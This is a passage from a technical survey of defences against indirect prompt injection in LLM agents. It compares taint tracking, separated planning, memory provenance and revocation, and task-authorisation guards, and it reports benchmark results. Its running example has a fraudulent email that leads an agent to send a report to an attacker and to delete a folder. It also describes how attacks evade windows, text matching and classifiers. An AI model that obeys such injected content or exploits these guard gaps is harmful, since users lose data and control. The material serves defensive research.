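A file can carry untrusted content into a new session, just as a note can. Zha and Wang's defence against this, RTW-A, distinguishes two ways of reading a file. An exposed read puts the file's content into a model's context or into another component that makes decisions. An opaque read lets an ordinary program examine the file and return only a limited result, such as an error code.

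If an untrusted source may have influenced a file, RTW-A allows opaque reads of it but blocks exposed reads while the agent can still take high-risk actions. This rule would cover the report in the example trace, which the agent edited after reading the email. A later session could run a program that checks the report's format and returns "valid" or "invalid", but the planning model couldn't read the report itself unless the agent first gave up the ability to send mail.

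RTW-A treats some files and memories differently:

- **Files that define the agent's identity or core rules:** The agent can never change these while it is running. An administrator has to install a signed update.
- **Notes for the current task:** The agent gets temporary permission to write these, and they cannot contain future tool calls or changes to permissions.
- **Long-term memories:** New notes go into a separate store that sessions do not load automatically. Code outside the model moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries little authority, and expires within a set time.

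The last check could accept the caterer's delivery day as a form with two fields, a supplier and a day of the week. It would reject a note that also included instructions on where to send future invoices, because free-form instructions do not fit the format. However, it would also accept a false delivery day, so moving a note into trusted memory is a form of endorsement.

Zha and Wang argue that these rules together prevent attacker-controlled content from passing through a saved file to a high-risk action. The proof requires the guard to control every exposed read and every high-risk action, and to keep labels between sessions. The label also has to stay with a file when the agent renames it, so the guard cannot identify files by name alone. Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework and that ordinary work continued, but they give no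 figures for false blocks or running time.

ActPlane can carry a label from a script to the programs that run it, but only on one machine. If the agent uploads the script to a shared drive, the system that downloads it needs to either receive the label with the script or treat the script as untrusted.

### Messages between agents

A main agent may send a research agent to read web pages while only the main agent can make payments. The guard has to join the label on the research agent's report with the main agent's label. If a message has no label, the safe choice is to treat it as untrusted.

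*AgentKernel* controls what a delegated agent may do. A sub-agent gets only part of its parent's permissions, and its credential expires no later than the parent's. When two agents share a session, the session can use only permissions that both of them hold. These limits reduce the damage a misled sub-agent can do directly, but the text the main agent receives still needs a record of what influenced it.

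Cryptographic verification can show which agent sent a message and who authorised it, but not whether that agent has just read an attacker's web page. *AgentKernel* still gives messages from verified agents a higher starting level of trust than messages from unverified ones. *MemLineage* is more cautious and classes messages as external when they come from other agents running on computers the user doesn't control.

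### Undoing the influence of a malicious source

Suppose the user discovers a week later that the caterer's email was fraudulent. The email is already labelled untrusted, so labelling it again doesn't help. The user needs to find and withdraw every note, file and message that drew on it.

Session labels show that the agent wrote a note in an untrusted session, but not which of the session's sources influenced it. So the user would have to withdraw everything the agent wrote after the read, and everything written in later sessions that loaded any of it. A windowed guard may have no record left.

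With a stored ancestry graph, software can follow links from the email to everything that descends from it. This search should include links below the threshold for blocking an action, because the aim is to find every item that might need checking. It will still miss any note whose parent the agent failed to record. When someone deletes an entry from MemLineage, the log keeps the original record and adds a marker with the reason, so an attacker cannot quietly erase the history.

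*AgentKernel* describes a similar cascade for permissions, in which revoking one agent's credential also invalidates the credentials of all its sub-agents. This stops those agents from acting again but does not by itself withdraw notes they have already written.

Finding the affected notes is only useful if the memory system stops returning them. Some systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it so users can consult the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that one reviewer can approve a software release and a newer rule that forbids this. They then asked an ordinary question and passed the retrieved text to an agent, using nine scenarios and nine language models.

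None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded the change, one did not expose the record's status to the application, and others recorded the status but could still return the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and, in every scenario, ranked the old one higher. Agents using those two systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of each policy, so nothing in their context showed which one was out of date.

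According to the paper's summary, no system enforces revocation by default, but its description of mem0 is more favourable. By default, mem0 withholds records that have an expiry marker, and it returned the old policy only when the researchers changed a setting. But when they supplied the new policy as ordinary text, mem0 added it without retiring the old one.

Taint labels would not have prevented these failures, because a trusted user wrote both policies. The memory system has to check whether a record is still valid each time it retrieves one. Shen and colleagues built a guard that does this by withholding records that the system marks as revoked or that conflict with their replacement.

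Such a guard would help with the fraudulent email only if the ancestry search had first marked the notes derived from it as revoked, because there may be no replacement note that conflicts with the false delivery day. The experiments used single outdated policies, so they don't measure how well a system can withdraw a whole chain of notes. No memory system can unsend the message that Ana received on Friday, and the ancestry record can only help the user identify it and send her a correction.

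## The three models compared on the same tasks, and how to combine them

The simplest way to compare the guards is by how they handle the same three calls in the example trace. A good guard allows e10 (the report to Ana) and stops e11 (the report to the attacker) and e12 (the folder deletion). The results in the table are for guards with a complete list of sources and sinks. Text matching here means searching untrusted text for each of a call's arguments, and causal estimation means estimating whether the agent would have made the call without that text.

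| Design | e10: report to Ana | e11: report to the attacker | e12: folder deletion | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session taint | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | One false block |
| Window of 5 events | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Two missed flows |
| Window of 6 events | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | One false block, two missed flows |
| Window of 8 events | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | One false block |
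| Separated planning | Allowed | Not requested | Not requested | None |
| Text matching | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | One missed flow |
| Causal estimation | Probably allowed | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | None, if the estimates are right |

The trace favours separated planning because the user's request already names the action, the report and the recipient. If the user had written "deal with whatever came in overnight", the planning model would have had to inspect the email, and FIDES would then have made the same decisions as session taint.

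The designs also differ in what they cost to run and in how they usually fail.

| | Session taint | Windowed taint | Separated planning | Text matching | Causal estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State kept | One label | Time or number of the latest untrusted read | Each hidden value and its label | Text of untrusted results | Full history of the run |
| Extra model calls | None | None | One per question about hidden text | None | One or more per checked call |
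| Changes to the agent | Few; a gateway can do it | Few; a gateway can do it | New planner that works with variables | Few; a gateway can do it | Access to the model's context |
| Control influence | Stopped at every sink | Stopped until the window closes | Limited to the answers the planner may read | Missed | Estimated |
| Typical false block | Any sink after a web search | A sink soon after a harmless read | A recipient taken from a genuine email | A short value that matches by chance | A call wrongly traced to a web page |
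| Typical missed flow | An unregistered source | A delayed attack | A false statement in a permitted message | A paraphrased instruction | Two sources that each suffice alone |

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare several such systems in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and find that developers can already add some guards to an unmodified agent. CaMeL and FIDES need a new planner, and CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many tokens. The paper describes it as an open question whether a guard that observes only tool calls and results can track derivation.

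### A support assistant that issues refunds

A support assistant has to act on text from strangers, such as a customer's complaint that gives the reason for a refund. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for guards of this kind, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks a designer can secure.

Session taint sends every refund to a person for approval. Windowed taint does the same on a busy queue, because each new ticket restarts the window. On a quiet queue, it lets a refund through without approval if the refund comes after the window has closed.

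Separated planning allows most of the work if the refund needs only a few values from the ticket. A quarantined model can return an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the sender, takes the amount from the company's records and refunds the original card. The attacker can't choose the payee or the amount, but a customer can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived.

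In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a high-value refund also needs a manager's approval for that one call. Their guard, APPA, can also block an action that has already happened, which would stop a second refund for the same order. But if the payment succeeds and the confirmation gets lost, APPA's log has no record of the refund, so the payment service needs its own protection against duplicates.

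### A coding agent that reads public issues

A coding agent has to read a public bug report, run commands to find the fault and propose a fix. Under session taint, it loses shell access as soon as it opens the report. Under a recent-event window, it regains access after a few local file reads, which any debugging session includes.

Separated planning works poorly here because each step depends on the contents of the report and the output of the previous command. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 such tasks, 20 of them on GitHub. Every task includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, so a guard can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn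 tasks.

A more practical approach is to move the sinks to the boundary of a disposable copy of the project. Commands that run inside the copy, with no credentials or network access, can do little harm, so the guard can apply session taint to what leaves it, such as a published package or a change to the shared code. Someone still has to review the fix, because a misleading bug report could get the agent to write code with a security flaw.

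### A research assistant that writes a report

An assistant that reads widely and only writes a report has few sinks, so session taint permits nearly all of its work. The main exception is the web fetch, which can leak private data. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies this kind of leak, proposes carrying taint labels into the arguments of network tools.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports that, in replays of AgentDojo runs, exempting web fetches from a strict guard raised the share of attacks that reached a harmful step from 2.0% to 5.8%. An assistant with no access to private data avoids most of this risk.

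The report itself can still be wrong, because a hostile document can bias the agent's judgement. Qu and colleagues find that guards on tool calls, including CaMeL, do not prevent this, and that filters for injected instructions help only a little. All three taint designs would let the agent deliver the biased report.

### Why published scores cannot be ranked

The published scores come from systems built for different purposes. For example, NeuroTaint audits completed runs, while FIDES prevents actions during a run. Systems with the same purpose may also use different information. *SafeFlow* (2026) tests several defences in one shared environment, but SafeFlow uses messages between agents and a provenance graph, while the other guards use only the prompt and the pending action. A higher score could therefore come from the extra information rather than a better method. Scores can also differ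 because systems use different lists of sources and sinks.

The attacks differ too. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts its attacks to each defence. PIGuard, a classifier that blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the adapted ones through. Some defences that limit what the agent can do still protected it.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks tool calls against rules written by a language model. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack disguised to make the rule-writing model permit a harmful call succeeded 2.6% of the time. The disguise may have weakened the attack, because it also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction.

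Recent models also resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks so well that no attacks may succeed even if the guard does nothing. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Luna followed no injections in Kravchenko and colleagues' 160 workspace cases, and GPT-5.2 followed none in Shavit's 20 runs.

Finally, the measured attack success rate depends on which step of an attack is counted. When Shavit let agents look up the user's own data without a check, the guard's rate rose from 3.3% to 11.4%. This measure counted the first step of each attack, which was often a harmless email search. When he counted the first harmful step instead, the rate stayed at 2.0%.

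Scores for completed tasks have a similar problem. Kolluri and colleagues define TCR@k as the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

They point out that earlier studies allowed protected agents no human approvals (k = 0) but compared them with unprotected agents that had no such limit. Part of the reported loss therefore comes from this restriction and would disappear if a person could approve blocked calls.

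### A fair test

A fair test would give every design the same sessions, labels, sinks and agent model. It would have two stages. Replaying recorded sessions shows which calls each guard would block, and live runs show whether the agent finds another way to do the task, or to carry out the attack. The test would need these features:

- **Delayed attacks.** The harmful call should come 0, 5, 20 or 100 events after the untrusted read, and in some cases in a later session. The attacker should know the length of any window.
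- **Harmless untrusted reads.** These should occur at several set rates, because they cause most of session taint's false blocks and can reopen a window by chance.
- **Both kinds of influence.** Some attacks should copy a value into the call, and others should only change which action the agent takes.
- **Labelling mistakes.** A repeat of the test with one source missing from the list would show how each design copes.
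- **An agent that needs protection.** The attacks must sometimes succeed when there is no guard.

A comparison should measure false blocks as a share of legitimate sink calls, and missed flows as a share of attacks that reach a sink. It should report approvals and completed tasks separately. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals only on completed tasks, so an agent that fails the difficult tasks can appear to need less supervision. Reporting TCR@k at several values of k avoids this problem. Narisetty and colleagues would also include attacks that try to persuade the person giving approval.

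### Two studies that come close

We found no study that tests all three designs in this way. Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the complete chain from evidence to action, though they don't claim the catalogue is exhaustive.

The closest comparison is the APPA study, which ran two versions of FIDES on the same tasks, models and attacks. One version tracked labels and checked sinks, much like session taint. The other also hid untrusted data and used a quarantined model. The table shows results on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, with a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. Each pair lists tasks completed, then successful attacks.

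| Agent model | FIDES, labels only | FIDES with hiding | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.8% / 25.0% | 24.2% / 5.0% | 70.0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 25.0% | 69.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.2% / 30.8% | 53.3% / 18.3% | 76.7% / 0% |

Hiding data reduced attacks with every model, but the loss in completed tasks ranged from none to more than half. The attack figures are weak evidence about session taint as a design, because every attack that got past the labels-only version used the unchecked path from memory to the user.

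On Bench-Corp, a set of office tasks created by Kravchenko and colleagues, APPA completed 87–91% of the runs and let no attacks through, while the two FIDES versions completed 36–46% and let through 26–35% of attacks. But the FIDES policies lacked rules that some tasks tested, such as a rule that a document may be sent only once. The researchers accept that the comparison applies only to these configurations. They did not test a windowed rule.

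Shavit's study is closer to the replay stage because it applies several policies to the same recorded GPT-4o runs. It reports attacks and blocked tasks separately. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan.

| Policy | Attacks that reached a harmful step | Legitimate tasks blocked |
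|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.7% | None |
| Only tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments in the plan; lookups of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps; no exemption | 2.0% | 31.1% |

The third policy also sent some calls for review, so it interrupted 25.4% of legitimate tasks in all. The replay assumes that a blocked agent never tries another route, which probably makes the security figures too favourable.

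Under the strictest policy, if a call failed an earlier check, the guard flagged any call in the next 30 seconds that reused text from that call. This rule caught only 1.7% of malicious calls. It isn't a fair test of windowed taint, because the window started at a suspicious call instead of an untrusted read, and the other checks had already caught most attacks.

### Combining the designs

A guard can combine two rules by blocking a call if either rule would block it, or only if both would. Blocking on either rule misses only the attacks that both rules miss, but it makes every false block that either rule makes. Requiring both rules leads to fewer false blocks but misses every attack that either rule misses.

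Session taint already blocks everything that windowed taint blocks, so it adds no protection if the designer lets an expired window lift the session's restrictions. The result is the same as windowed taint alone. Text matching has the same problem, because an argument can match untrusted text only after the agent has read some, and by then the session is already tainted. If the guard lifts the restriction whenever it finds no match, the result is the same as text matching alone.

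| Combination | e10: report to Ana | e11: report to the attacker | e12: folder deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session taint, lifted when a six-event window closes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Session taint, lifted if no argument comes from untrusted text | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Session taint, except for one exact call chosen before the first untrusted read | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
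| Session taint, with text matches shown in approval requests | Asks | Asks and marks the recipient | Asks |

The third combination makes all three decisions correctly. At e1, before the agent reads the email, the planning model records that it will send the weekly report to Ana once. The guard fixes the tool, the file and the recipient, and later allows that call even though the session is untrusted. The exception was based only on trusted text, so the attacker can't widen it. An attacker could still get the agent to send the report too early, or change the report's contents.

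Shavit's plans covered every call in 84.9% of the attack-free runs, which suggests that such exceptions could apply widely. With session taint as the default, a call missing from the plan would trigger an approval request only if the agent had already read something untrusted.

Windows are more useful for adding restrictions than for removing them. A guard could send an alert when a sink call comes soon after an untrusted read, or limit how many messages the agent sends. *Silent Egress* recommends per-session limits, along with checks for data that leaves in small pieces. An hourly limit of five messages would still allow 40 in an eight-hour session. Neither kind of limit would prevent a single harmful deletion.

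Estimates of derivation can block calls that the guard would otherwise allow. Strict session taint leaves few such calls, but there are more after a user endorses an email or when FIDES accepts an untrusted message body. Estimates can also help a person decide which approval requests to examine first. The guard must still ask about calls with a low score, because text matching would give the deletion at e12 a low score.

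One of Shavit's results challenges the rule that estimates should never remove a block. He had a language model review the calls flagged under the third policy in his table, and it cleared 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The model never received the tool results, which gave it some protection from manipulation, but an attacker's words could still reach it through a call's arguments. Nobody designed attacks to fool it, so the result is a better reason to test such reviewers further than to rely on them.

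### Checking whether the user's task authorises an action

Taint tracking asks who influenced an action. A guard can also ask whether the user's task permits the action at all. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, present a guard that does this just before each call runs:

1. It translates the call into a standard form that gives the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that most directly prompted it.
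2. It checks whether the current authority covers that action and target. Only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority, and each grant has a time limit. The authority for one step can be narrower than for the whole task, but never wider.
3. For sensitive calls, it estimates the risk. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one can't authorise a call outside the task.
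4. It allows, logs, inspects, isolates or blocks the call, or asks the user. It also keeps a record so that it can recognise risky sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting a server.

In the example trace, AIRGuard should allow e10 because the user asked for it. It should stop e11 because the recipient came only from the email, and it should stop e12 because the user did not ask the agent to delete anything. If the planning model requested the deletion by mistake in a trusted session, taint tracking would allow it, but AIRGuard could still stop it.

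The check is weaker when the request is vague. If the user had asked the agent to free up disk space, deleting a backup folder might fall within the task, and only a taint label would show that an outsider could have influenced the choice of folder. This gap is important because *AutoDojo* found that attacks were much more successful when the user's request left details open.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on skills and helper scripts, and 50 legitimate tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones in areas such as finance and law. Half of its malicious tasks are direct attacks, so its figures don't measure indirect injection alone. Each cell gives the result without AIRGuard, then with it.

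| Agent model | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: legitimate tasks completed | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% / 6.0% | 94.0% / 76.0% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 88.0% / 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% / 1.0% | 90.0% / 72.0% | 36.3% / 5.5% | 88.0% / 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.0% / 4.0% | 86.0% / 75.0% | 13.2% / 8.8% | 94.0% / 90.0% |
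| GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0% / 3.0% | 90.0% / 78.0% | 63.7% / 9.9% | 94.0% / 94.0% |

Most of AIRGuard's protection came from enforcement outside the model. Adding its policy to GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, without the rest of the guard, reduced attack success on DTAP-150 from 22% to 17%. The full guard reduced it to 4%. When attacks on the two GPT models still succeeded in AgentTrap, the most common reason was that AIRGuard did not recognise the decisive action as risky.

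AIRGuard also blocked too much, lowering the completion rate for legitimate DTAP-150 tasks by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two rival defences did worse. Agents completed 52–60% of these tasks with ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports a decision, and 42–52% with MELON, which reruns the agent with part of its input hidden.

Some of AIRGuard's success against attacks may come from the same over-blocking. One AgentTrap attack was meant to make the agent publish a misleading supplier ranking. AIRGuard denied the agent's first request, to read the supplier list, but let it read seven other documents. The agent never produced the ranking. Qin and colleagues credit the blocked read with disrupting the attack, but an honest ranking would probably have needed the same list.
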